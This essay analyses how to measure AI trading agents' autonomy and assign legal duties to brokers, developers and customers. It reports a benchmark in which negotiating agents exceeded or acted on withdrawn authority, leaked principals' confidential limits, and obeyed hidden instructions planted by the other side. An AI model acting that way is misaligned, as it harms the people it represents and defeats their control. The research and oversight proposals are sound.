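One widely reused scale ranks agents by the role the user plays. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without the user's involvement. The trading examples in the table are illustrative.

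| Level | User's role | What the user does | A trading agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | Looks up prices on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Drafts a list of companies for the owner to edit |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Asks whether the owner prefers steady payers or high yields |
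| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles | Picks the companies and asks for a yes |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | Trades alone |

The ROAR rule would be at level 5 because nobody needs to be present, even though it leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. An agent that chooses a whole portfolio and asks its owner to tap "yes" is at level 4. The scale ranks agents by how little the user is involved, so an agent that decides less can rank higher.

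Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by giving it a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement until it succeeds often enough. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. They sketch this procedure but report no trial. A weak model would need more help than a strong one, so the level would depend partly on capability, although Feng and colleagues want to keep the two separate. The procedure also needs a definition of success, and an instruction like "Grow this $10,000" doesn't provide one.

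Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** runs from acting only as the principal dictates to doing every task without oversight.
- **Efficacy** is how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal to generating new goals and interpreting vague ones.
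- **Generality** runs from no tasks at all to every kind of mental work that people do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up an agent's scores for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy and generality, while Claude scores 3 for both. Goal complexity comes closest to breadth, because an agent has to interpret an instruction like "Grow this $10,000" before it can act. Efficacy is harder to apply to trading because it depends on whether the agent works in a simulation, through people, or directly on physical objects, and an agent that trades without asking does none of these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy levels as a rough guide, and they don't test whether different people would assign the same levels.

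Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, did run such a test. They used code inspection, which means reading the software that connects a language model to its tools without running it. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents, at one of three levels on each of five attributes. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 if raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

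| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
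| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which the researchers call substantial. Agreement was lowest on what actions the software could take, partly because developers add their own tools. Human involvement was easier to score because AutoGen controls it with a single setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement.

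An inspector can examine an agent's code with little effort and before the agent has had a chance to harm anyone. But the code doesn't contain the owner's instruction, so an inspector would give the same score to two agents running the same software, even if one was told to buy 10 shares of Ford and the other to grow $10,000.

### Scales published in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later applied the five user roles to 30 products and found that most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4, depending on the request. Business platforms were often at level 1 or 2 while someone designed an agent, then between levels 3 and 5 once the agent was running. A level therefore has to describe one mandate with its settings rather than a whole product.

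Two other frameworks add reversibility. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) ranks what an agent can do separately from what a company allows it to do. At the third permitted level, an agent's actions need human approval, a way to reverse them, or some other limit on harm. This is practical for a company deciding what to permit, but someone who knows only that an agent is at level 3 can't tell which of those protections it has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses separate scales for human involvement and for what an agent can affect. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A draft that someone can still edit is at level 4 of the second scale, and a payment is at level 5.

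The names of the levels can also mislead, because different scales use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead.

Few of these scales come with evidence that people apply them consistently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers rated how much 20 people delegated to AI, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level in half the cases and were never more than one level apart. That is good enough for studying trends, but if a legal duty began at level 3, the two raters could disagree about who owed it. Agreement was much higher in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), at 0.93 on a different statistic, but there the raters classified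 developers' survey answers about how much autonomy they would accept. Stated preferences are probably easier to classify than behaviour. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) uses one rater per score and acknowledges that its reliability is unknown.

### A sum, a product or the worst value

None of these scales combines frequency, breadth, revocability and real approval. Suppose a platform scores each of the four from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most worrying value. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which with equal weights is the average. The platform could also multiply them, or publish all four as a profile and let the highest score set the level. The agents and scores in this table are invented.

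| | Frequency | Breadth | Cost of undoing | Decisions nobody considered | Average | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling agent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.4 |
| Payment agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Share agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.020 | 1.0 |

The payment agent sends cryptocurrency to a firm's suppliers a few times a month, and its owner properly checks nine payments in ten. If the tenth goes to the wrong wallet, the money is gone. The average ranks this agent as the least worrying of the three because its three low scores offset its extreme score for how hard its actions are to undo. Raising that measure's weight to one third would put the agent above the middling one. But that leaves less weight for the other measures, so an agent with extreme breadth and scores of 0.1 elsewhere would fall from 0.33 to 0.30.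 Anthropic similarly warned that the reassuring averages in its usage study could obscure the few agents with the most risk and autonomy.

Multiplying the scores causes a different error. The share agent runs a whole account alone, but it buys only large companies' shares, which are cheap to sell. It therefore scores low on how hard its decisions are to undo, and that one score pulls its product below the middling agent's. Multiplying makes sense for estimating losses, since an owner loses most when mistakes are frequent, large, hard to undo and unnoticed. But it is a poor measure of discretion, because the share agent chose everything in the account.

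Letting the highest score set the level catches both agents. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to grade how well developers have engineered an agent, not how autonomous it is. An agent must meet minimum requirements for each level, however well it does elsewhere. The paper cites an older checklist for machine-learning systems that takes the lowest of four section scores, so that developers can't neglect any section.

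Under a highest-score rule, one doubtful measurement can decide the level. When AI judges graded the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 AgentStripes levels stayed the same, but when the judges saw different evidence, only 11 of 22 did. A partial improvement also does not lower the level. If the share agent's owner cut its trading by half, its level would not change. Adding up the scores is better for tracking one agent over time.

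### The three instructions, measured

Applied literally, the highest-score rule would put the Ford order at the top whenever approvals are off, because nobody considers the agent's choice of when to buy. It works better to use real approval to correct the other measures. Decisions that the owner properly considered come off the agent's count, and a choice counts as closed if she properly considers at least four proposals in five. The level is then the highest of the remaining three, using these bands:

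| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (decisions per intervention) | Up to 1 | Over 1, up to 20 | Over 20 |
| Breadth (open choices besides price and time) | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| Cost of undoing | Under 5% | 5% to 50% | Over 50% |

The bands and the levels are illustrative, and no regulator uses them.

The next table covers the first month of the $10,000 account, with the active version of the growth agent. "Read" means the owner considers nine proposals in ten, and "unread" means she considers one in ten. The Ford order has only one proposal, which she either considers or doesn't. The last three rows assume a human broker who does the same things and earns only commissions.

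| | Buy 10 shares of Ford today | Buy dividend stocks, within the two caps | Grow this $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's decisions (and rate per intervention), approvals off | 1 (1) | 11 (11) | 50 (50) |
| Approvals on and read | 0 (0) | 2 (0.2) | 7 (0.2) |
| Approvals on but unread | 1 (1) | 10 (5) | 45 (7.5) |
| Open choices besides price and time, approvals off or unread | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Approvals on and read | 0 | 1 | 1 |
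| Cost of undoing a purchase | About 2% | About 2% | About 2%, if it buys large companies |
| Most it can spend without asking, approvals off | The price of 10 shares | $5,000 | The whole $10,000, and more if it sells and buys again |
| **Level**, approvals off | Low | Medium | High |
| Approvals on and read | Low | Low | Low |
| Approvals on but unread | Low | Medium | High |
| **SEC's line**, approvals off | Broker | Probably broker, if he stops after spending the $5,000 | Adviser |
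| Approvals on and read | Broker | Broker | Probably broker, unless he agreed to monitor the account continuously |
| Approvals on but unread | Broker | Probably broker | Probably adviser, if the customer couldn't judge the trades |

Even when the owner reads the proposals, the agent still has one open choice because it decides which trades to propose. Leib's broker also decided which trades to propose, but Leib kept control.

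Switching approvals on doesn't change the level if the owner doesn't read the requests. The growth agent's rate falls from 50 to 7.5, but the agent still settles 45 of the 50 decisions. The passive growth agent, which buys one index fund, makes only three decisions but is still at the high level because of its breadth.

A "low" rating understates the discretion of the growth agent with an attentive owner. She sees each trade, but the agent never shows her the time frame or risk limit it has chosen, and neither is among the six choices inside an order. The platform could fix this by asking her to approve the plan as well.

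Assigning a level also requires knowing how carefully Ruth reads. She caught nine of ten planted errors, but ten are too few to show that her true rate meets the 80% the rule requires. At the same catch rate, it would take roughly 70 planted errors to put the whole confidence interval above 80%. Without that many, the result for an owner like Ruth with the growth instruction is "low to high". Naik and colleagues also report a range when the evidence isn't enough to choose a single level, which happened with 12 of their 30 agents.

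The levels match the SEC's line fairly well, but not exactly. The dividend mandate is the least certain case, because its parameters may not be specific enough. The broker has little discretion under the growth instruction when the customer is attentive, but continuous monitoring could still make him an adviser. If the customer approves trades she can't judge, limb (B) of section 3(a)(35) may count them as the broker's decisions.

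### How firms could game the levels

If a high level brings duties, firms will want a low one. The easiest way to get it is to ask for approvals that nobody reads. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a weighted sum that is open to this:

autonomy score = *w*₁ × share of tasks the agent set for itself + *w*₂ × (1 − share of tasks on which it consulted someone)

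With equal weights, an agent that sets 90% of its tasks itself and never consults anyone scores 0.95. If it asks about every task, it scores 0.45, even if the user approves everything without reading it. In Trumpler and colleagues' test, a simulated supply chain, the "user" was a function that always approved. They did this to keep the user's answers from influencing the results, but as a result, agents lowered their scores by requesting approval that was guaranteed.

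Too many approval requests can also widen the agent's mandate, because people tire of approving things and give the agent much broader access than it needs. Addy Osmani, who writes about software engineering, calls this "permission laundering." A customer who receives 50 trivial requests a day may soon be glad to switch them off. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) also describes the temptation to treat a high level as a badge of status. A firm might advertise its agent as highly autonomous but describe it to a regulator as a tool that follows orders.

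A firm could also split one broad mandate into many narrow ones. For example, it could replace "Grow this $10,000" with 20 mandates, each telling the agent to buy $500 of any one American company by Friday. Each mandate is at the low level because it leaves open only the choice of company, but together they determine the whole account. Measuring discretion by account rather than by mandate solves most of this problem. Measuring it in bits also helps, because the bits from independent choices add together. If each mandate leaves 512 equally likely companies, the 20 together leave 180 bits. Neither remedy works if the owner's money is spread over several platforms and each has data on only its own part.

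Vague instructions can be mistaken for parameters. An instruction such as "Buy undervalued companies worth over $1 billion, with strong fundamentals and a share price under $1,000" leaves the agent to decide what "undervalued" and "strong" mean. A simple check is to ask the platform, before the mandate starts, for a list of every security that qualifies. If the platform can't produce the list without relying on the agent's judgment, the customer hasn't set the parameters.

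Default settings are harder to attribute. A platform could preset a risk level, a list of 30 companies and a monthly schedule, and let the customer press "start". The agent and the customer would then both decide almost nothing. People tend to leave defaults alone. Cihon and colleagues found that developers kept most of AutoGen's defaults. A fair count would treat a setting as the customer's decision only if she changed it or chose it from real alternatives, and would otherwise attribute it to the firm. This could weaken the firm's legal position, because a person at the firm chose the 30 companies and the firm could no longer argue that only software had made the decision.

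### An agent that handles email

Email has no account balance or order ticket, so it is a good test of how much the method depends on finance. An owner might tell an agent to accept Dana's invitation for Friday, to answer customers' routine questions without promising refunds, or to handle the owner's inbox. Each instruction leaves more to the agent than the one before, much like the three trading instructions.

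Existing scales produce conflicting ratings for email agents. In Anthropic's usage study, automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, although sending a reminder leaves the agent little to decide. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email and managed files, and rated them only level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires an agent to reliably recognise when a task is beyond it and hand it back, which these agents could not do. An agent moves up that scale by learning when to ask for help, but asking for help lowers its number of decisions per intervention.

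Frequency still works for email, with some care about what to count. A reply that follows the owner's template is not a decision, and a policy such as declining all sales calls counts as one decision. Staufer and colleagues found that some business agents start work when a message arrives. A stranger's email does not count as an intervention by the principal, even if it determines what the agent does next.

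Measuring breadth requires a new list of choices: whether to reply, to whom, what to reveal, what to promise and when. Bits are misleading if they measure the wording, since an agent can word the same refusal of an invitation in many ways. Someone would first have to sort the replies by meaning.

Reversal cost doesn't work for messages, because they have no price to divide by. Safin and Balta's distinction between drafts and final actions is a good substitute, since the owner can delete a draft but can't take back a sent message. Planted errors work well because a platform could address a draft to the wrong client and see whether the owner notices, as long as it blocks the message from being sent.

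| Measure | Email | Household purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per intervention | Works | Works |
| Turnover and cost-to-equity ratios | Fail | Fail |
| Open choices | Needs a new list | Works, with the shop added |
| Bits | Works after sorting replies by meaning | Works |
| Halt time | Works | Works |
| Reversal cost | Fails; use drafts and sent messages instead | Works, with a minimum sum |
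| Planted errors | Works | Works |

### An agent that buys groceries

Household purchases are closer to trading, because each one has an item, a quantity and a price. Most of the measures also apply to an agent told to keep the kitchen stocked for up to $150 a week, but turnover does not, because the family eats what the agent buys.

The highest-score rule works badly when reversal cost is measured as a percentage. If an agent buys a $4 lettuce that the shop won't take back, the reversal cost is 100%, so the rule puts the agent at the high level. If reversing the sale of a $10,000 portfolio costs 2%, the rule treats that as low, even though the owner loses $200. The measure also needs a minimum sum, below which the owner doesn't care whether she gets the money back.

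Even with that correction, the grocery agent stays at the high level for breadth, since it decides whether to buy, what to buy, how much and where. That level is accurate because the owner has left nearly all the shopping to it. But the weekly cap limits the damage from its worst week to $150 and some odd dinners, so she could reasonably do no more than glance at the receipt.

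## Duties and oversight at each level

A level is useful only if it triggers a requirement, such as a record the platform must keep or a person who must check the agent's trades. American law already gives brokers more duties as their discretion grows. Courts and regulators wrote these rules decades apart and for human brokers, but the rules correspond fairly well to the levels of the three trading instructions.

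### What a broker owes with and without discretion

Before deciding who had controlled the accountant Sheldon Leib's account, the Michigan judge in *Leib* listed a broker's duties in each kind of account. If the customer decides what to buy and sell, the broker must:

- study a stock well enough to know its nature, price and prospects before recommending it;
- carry out orders promptly, in the way that serves the customer best;
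- explain the risks of buying or selling a particular security;
- avoid self-dealing and disclose any personal interest in a stock he recommends;
- not misrepresent any fact that matters to the trade;
- trade only after the customer authorises it.

These duties apply to one trade at a time and end when it closes. They don't cover the overall pattern of trading, so a customer who wants to trade heavily in speculative stocks may do so.

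If the broker decides, he becomes the customer's fiduciary in a broad sense. He no longer needs permission for each trade, but he must:

- manage the account according to the customer's needs and objectives;
- keep up with changes in the market and act to protect the customer's interests;
- tell the customer about each completed trade;
- explain the practical effect and the risks of the way he is trading.

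Because a broker who takes de facto control owes this second set too, duties depend on exercised discretion as well as granted discretion.

Robinhood's phone notifications already tell customers about each completed trade, but no single notification explains the effect of how an agent trades, which the widow in *Hecht* never understood. An agent with the growth instruction would need to send a different kind of message, such as a monthly note on its turnover, costs and risk.

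### Written authority and review

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* also requires that, before a broker uses any discretionary power, the customer authorise "a stated individual or individuals" in writing and the firm accept the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and frequently review these accounts for trading that is too large or too frequent for the customer's resources.

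Rule 3260 doesn't apply when the customer has named the security and a definite amount and the broker chooses only the price or the time. For ordinary customers, this exemption lasts until the end of the business day unless the customer signs and dates an instruction to extend it. The broker must note any use of this discretion on the order ticket. A narrower exemption lets firms move customers in bulk from one money market fund to another, for example after a merger of funds, if the customers have had at least 30 days to object after a letter comparing the funds and haven't done so.

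"Buy 10 shares of Ford today" fits the price and time exemption almost word for word, including the deadline. The dividend instruction doesn't fit because the agent picks the companies. A firm exceeds the SEC's limit for brokers only when its discretion is no longer temporary or limited. Together, the two rules create three tiers. The Ford order needs no written grant of discretion. The dividend instruction needs one, but the firm would probably still be a broker. The growth instruction would make the firm an adviser.

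These tiers match the low, medium and high levels for all three instructions, but not for every mandate. An order for a bond with a set rating and maturity is at the low level because it leaves one choice open besides price and time, but Rule 3260 still requires written authority because the customer has not named the bond.

Rule 3260 is awkward to apply to software because an AI agent is not an individual whom the customer can name. A brokerage could name an employee responsible for its in-app agent, but that employee couldn't predict most of the agent's trades. If the customer uses an outside agent, the brokerage can argue that the rule doesn't apply because neither it nor its staff has discretionary power.

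Approving every order is also a lot of work. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts placed two discretionary orders a day, and a supervisor spent 30 seconds on each, the firm would need more than 300 full-time supervisors. They would probably become careless, like the testers who approved a coding agent's dangerous commands. Software would have to check most orders, and people would review samples and unusual cases.

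FINRA's *Rule 408T. Discretionary Power in Customers' Accounts*, as it stood in 2024, had two further requirements that would suit AI agents. Firms had to mark each discretionary order as discretionary when they entered it, and the reviewer could not be the person exercising the discretion. Marking orders takes little effort and would help because an order looks the same whether the customer or the agent thought of the company. A separate reviewer is harder to provide with software. A second copy of the same model is technically separate but might overlook the same mistakes, so the firm should plant errors for the reviewer as well.

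### Recommendations and continuing advice

Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends a trade, a strategy or a type of account to a retail customer, regardless of who has discretion. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and may not put its own interest first. The SEC divided this duty into four obligations. The broker must disclose the important facts about the relationship and its conflicts, take reasonable care over the recommendation, have policies for dealing with conflicts, and have policies for complying with the regulation as a whole.

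The owner who orders 10 shares of Ford has received no recommendation. An agent that proposes ten dividend companies for approval seems to be making ten recommendations, but the regulation applies only if those recommendations count as the broker's own. The regulation does not cover a developer that isn't a broker-dealer.

The SEC explained in Release IA-5248, its 2019 interpretation of an investment adviser's fiduciary duty, that the agreement between adviser and client shapes the duty. A client who pays a regular fee for continuous management can expect the adviser to monitor her investments, but one who pays once for a financial plan generally can't. Within the high level, a firm would therefore owe less if its agent makes a single allocation and shuts down than if its agent keeps trading.

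An adviser and client can agree to narrow the adviser's fiduciary duty if the adviser discloses enough for the client to give informed consent, but they can't waive the duty altogether. The SEC's example of a prohibited waiver is a term stating that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary. If a court decided that a platform was an adviser because of what its agent did, a term assigning every investment decision to the customer would not remove the platform's duty.

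### What each level could require

The next table turns these rules into requirements for each level. It is illustrative, and no regulator has adopted it. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest existing duties | *Leib*'s six duties for single trades | Rule 3260, and Regulation Best Interest if the broker recommends | *Leib*'s duties for discretionary accounts, and the adviser's fiduciary duty |
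| What the platform records | The instruction, the order, and the price and time the agent chose | The written mandate, and a mark on every discretionary order | The agent's time frame and risk limit, its reasons, and reviews that led to no trade |
| Who reviews, and when | The customer, after the trade | The firm: software checks each order, and a person samples them weekly | A person independent of the agent reviews the whole plan before it starts and every quarter |
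| When the agent must ask | If it can't carry out the order as written | Before it goes beyond the mandate, for example by selling when the owner mentioned only buying | Before it sets or changes the owner's objectives, or if it lacks facts about her needs |
| Which conflicts the firm discloses | How it earns money from the order | Any payment that could favour one security over another | Any income that grows with the agent's trading or its use of the model |

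A platform may not know an agent's level of discretion. Ruth's test with ten planted errors, for example, gave a result of "low to high". In such cases, the platform should apply the duties of the highest level in the range, which also gives it a reason to run more tests.

The hardest part to specify is when the agent must ask for more information. Suppose two owners type "Grow this $10,000", and one will need the money in March to replace a roof. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* proves that if a system has the same information about two clients whose best portfolios differ, no rule for choosing can guarantee the best portfolio for both. A more capable model wouldn't help, because only the owner knows the missing fact. In the paper's simulation, leaving out clients' liabilities produced portfolios that broke a liquidity requirement in two of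 eight cases, even though the software followed its instructions.

In the EU, a firm may not recommend an investment if it lacks the client information it needs to judge whether the investment is suitable. In Switzerland, the firm must instead tell the client that it can't make that judgment. The EU rule would work well for an agent at the high level, which would not trade until it knew when the owner needed the money and how much she could afford to lose.

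The same paper proposes writing conflicts of interest into the agent's instructions as a number. A wealth manager would tell the software to choose the permitted option with the highest value of:

*λ* × client's outcome + (1 − *λ*) × manager's outcome

The software then accepts a loss for the client only if the manager gains at least *λ* ÷ (1 − *λ*) times as much. At *λ* = 0.5 the manager's gain must at least equal the client's loss, and at *λ* = 0.95 it must be at least 19 times as large. In six of the eight simulated cases, the formula selected a more elaborate service than was best for the client. In those cases, clients lost between €1,178 and €2,264, and managers gained between €3,062 and €10,381.

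A client who sees only the recommendation can't tell whose interests produced it. Stating *λ* gives a reviewer a weight to challenge, and a client might reasonably object to any value below one. The reviewer would also have to check the units, because a firm can favour itself even with *λ* close to one by measuring its own outcome in smaller units.

Retail platforms have similar conflicts. Many commission-free brokers earn money from the trading firms they send orders to, so they earn more when an agent trades more often. A platform that bills by the token earns more when an agent reviews a portfolio every minute instead of once a week.

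### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA has so far offered firms suggestions about agents rather than rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It listed the ways in which agents could harm investors, such as acting without human approval, exceeding the authority that the user gave or meant to give, and reasoning in so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggested that firms consider:

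- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data;
- where to put a person in the loop;
- how to track the agent's actions and decisions;
- how to restrict what the agent can do.

FINRA added that supervision may need to suit "the type and scope" of the agent. This is close to the idea of graded duties, but FINRA named no levels. In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, asked firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

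The next edition came out on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents now include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and narrow access to systems, with no access to those used for trading, payments and account changes.

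That last suggestion can't apply to a retail agentic account, because the account's purpose is to let an agent trade. FINRA was presumably thinking of agents that firms use in their own work, for example to summarise documents. Its suggestions about logs and shutdown authority would work equally well for customers' agents.

### Checking an agent's log for breaches

A duty is easier to enforce if a platform can tell when an agent has broken it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five duties from the Restatement of Agency into checks that a program can run on an agent's log. In the resulting test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an AI agent negotiates for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales.

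The principal's mandate has two thresholds. An agent seeking a refund might be free to accept $200 or more, required to ask before accepting anything between $150 and $200, and forbidden to accept less than $150. The agent also needs the principal's permission to share some documents. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through.

The other side follows a fixed script. It offers more if the agent produces the right evidence or escalates the complaint. If the agent reveals the lowest amount its principal would accept, the other side offers exactly that and goes no higher, so the amount lost through the breach of confidence can be measured.

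Liu wrote seven versions of each of 252 situations, varying how the other side behaves, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. Seventeen open-weight models took part in 1,435 of them.

| Duty | What the program looks for | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | An agreement worse than the principal's limit | 1% to 26% of negotiations |
| Obedience | An agreement or a shared document that needed approval and didn't have it | 2% to 23% |
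| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2% to 80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis | 3% to 33% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount that the other side hasn't offered | 0% to 27% |
| Diligence | Taking the matter higher when an institution refuses to move | Done in 7% to 75% of those cases |

Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The models managed this in 6% to 75% of negotiations. A simple rule-based program managed 92%, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

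A principal who saw only the final agreement would miss most of this. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reached agreement in 82% of negotiations, as often as the rule-based program. But it secured only 32% of the available gain for its principal, compared with the program's 70%.

The agents also sometimes acted on authority that the principal had withdrawn. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of the agreements they reached met the old limit but not the new one. When the other side hid an instruction to the agent in its message, the models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases.

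Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to its instructions made no significant difference. More elaborate instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%. Code that blocked unauthorised actions stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not prevent leaks. Similarly, a brokerage that rejects orders above $500 would not prevent leaks, because it can enforce the cap without knowing what the agent has told anyone.

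The breach rates may not apply to the agents people connect to brokerages. Liu tested none of the leading commercial models and ran the tested models with little or no reasoning. The scripted opponent also takes more advantage of leaks than today's AI negotiators do.

Such checks are harder to use for investments, and this difficulty is more lasting. The program can test loyalty because the principal has stated a limit. "Grow this $10,000" contains no limit, so a log can't show whether putting the money into three small companies was disloyal, imprudent or just unlucky. Automatic checks therefore work best for narrow mandates, and a person still has to judge whether the agent met the duties that matter most under broad ones.

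### Who owes the duties

Software can't owe a duty, so the candidates are the customer, the brokerage, the developer, or some combination of them.

The case for holding the customer responsible for everything an agent does starts from the idea that the agent is a tool. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. The customer picked the model, wrote the instruction and will keep any profit. If brokerages were responsible for agents they didn't choose, they might block outside agents, and customers would then have to use whichever agent their broker preferred.

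This is convincing for the Ford order and the ROAR rule, but much less so for the growth instruction, because the owner can't owe a fiduciary duty to herself. Making her solely responsible settles who bears the loss, but it also means nobody has to act in her interest.

The brokerage is the easiest party to regulate. It holds the money, sees every order and already employs people to supervise trading. It can reject an order above a cap, and it could notice a model making the same mistake in a thousand accounts, which no customer could do. FINRA also expects brokerages to supervise work outsourced to vendors, so a brokerage that builds another company's model into its own app would find it hard to argue that it has no duty to supervise the agent.

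When a customer uses an outside agent, the brokerage usually sees the orders but not the instruction, so it can't tell whether a purchase of bank shares follows from "buy dividend stocks" or contradicts "avoid banks". It could require agents to submit the instruction with their first order. Otherwise it can fairly be held responsible only for what it sees, such as the amount of trading and any limits the customer enters as settings.

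The developer has the most influence over how the agent behaves. Liu gave all 17 models the same instructions and scenarios, yet their rate of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A customer choosing a model can't easily see that difference, and the checklist result suggests that more careful instructions may not correct it. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work on AI agents that act quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. If the customer can't discipline the agent, there is more reason to hold the developer responsible for its conduct. The House Democrats who wrote to the SEC in June also raised "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

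But the developer knows nothing about the owner except what she or the brokerage tells its model. If anyone can download the model, as with all 17 in Liu's test, the developer can't see what agents do with it or stop them. The developer could more reasonably be responsible for obedience and confidentiality, which are much the same for every user, than for whether a portfolio suits a particular user.

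Desai and Riedl propose treating agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, which fits this narrower role. A developer could build and test for obedience without waiting for a court to decide whether an AI agent is legally an agent. But a customer couldn't use the list to determine whom to sue when the engineering fails.

Sharing the duties would let each party answer for what it controls. The paper on nested delegation applies this to a human wealth manager who uses AI. The manager is the client's agent and the software's principal, and each possible failure needs a different remedy. If the client left something out, someone should ask her. If the manager translated her wishes badly, someone should review his instructions. If the software departed from those instructions, better testing should catch it. The manager stays responsible for his instructions even when the software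 follows them perfectly.

In a retail agentic account, nobody fills the manager's role. The owner types one sentence, and the model turns it into a strategy and carries it out. The brokerage comes closest to filling the role when the agent is part of its app, because under Atkins's principle it is responsible for a tool it deploys, but nobody does when the agent comes from outside.

Shared responsibility therefore requires one party that the customer can claim against first. This could be the brokerage, which would then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault, much as a card issuer refunds a disputed charge and recovers it from the merchant. The brokerage would need a contract with the developer, so brokerages would probably admit fewer agents. That loss of choice might not be worth it for narrow mandates, but it seems justified at the high level, because a customer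 who hands over a whole account needs at least one firm that has agreed to act in her interest.

### A single threshold

Graded duties are complicated, so a legislature might prefer a single threshold. For example, full fiduciary duties could begin once an agent may trade without approval, which is where ESMA separates portfolio management from other services. Firms and customers would know whether the duties applied, and nobody would have to count decisions or plant errors.

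A single threshold is vulnerable to structuring, a term from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a larger deposit into several smaller ones. A platform could similarly avoid every duty by keeping approvals switched on and sending requests that nobody reads.

Graded duties reduce the harm from structuring more than they reduce the incentive to do it. Suppose full duties cost a platform $60 a year for each account, and one account in ten is close enough to the threshold that the platform could move it below. With a single threshold, the platform can save an average of $6 per account. With three levels costing $0, $30 and $60, moving an account down one level saves only $30, but perhaps twice as many accounts are near a boundary, so the average saving is again $6. However, an account moved from high to medium keeps its written mandate,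 marked orders and regular review, while an account moved below a single threshold loses all these protections.

More boundaries also mean more disputes about which level an account belongs in. A regulator that can't measure the levels reliably may do better with a single rough boundary, as long as it checks whether customers really consider what they approve.

### Duties at every level

The other alternative is to stop asking who had control, as FINRA did with its suitability rule, Rule 2111. The rule used to prohibit an excessive series of recommended trades only if the broker had actual or de facto control of the account. In 2018 FINRA proposed to drop that condition. The condition had protected brokers who recommended far too many trades to customers capable of refusing them, and it had required customers to show that they could not run their own accounts.

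The SEC's 2019 Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades, taken together, is not excessive and is in the customer's best interest, whoever controls the account. FINRA removed the control condition from Rule 2111 on June 30, 2020, the day brokers had to start complying with the new regulation.

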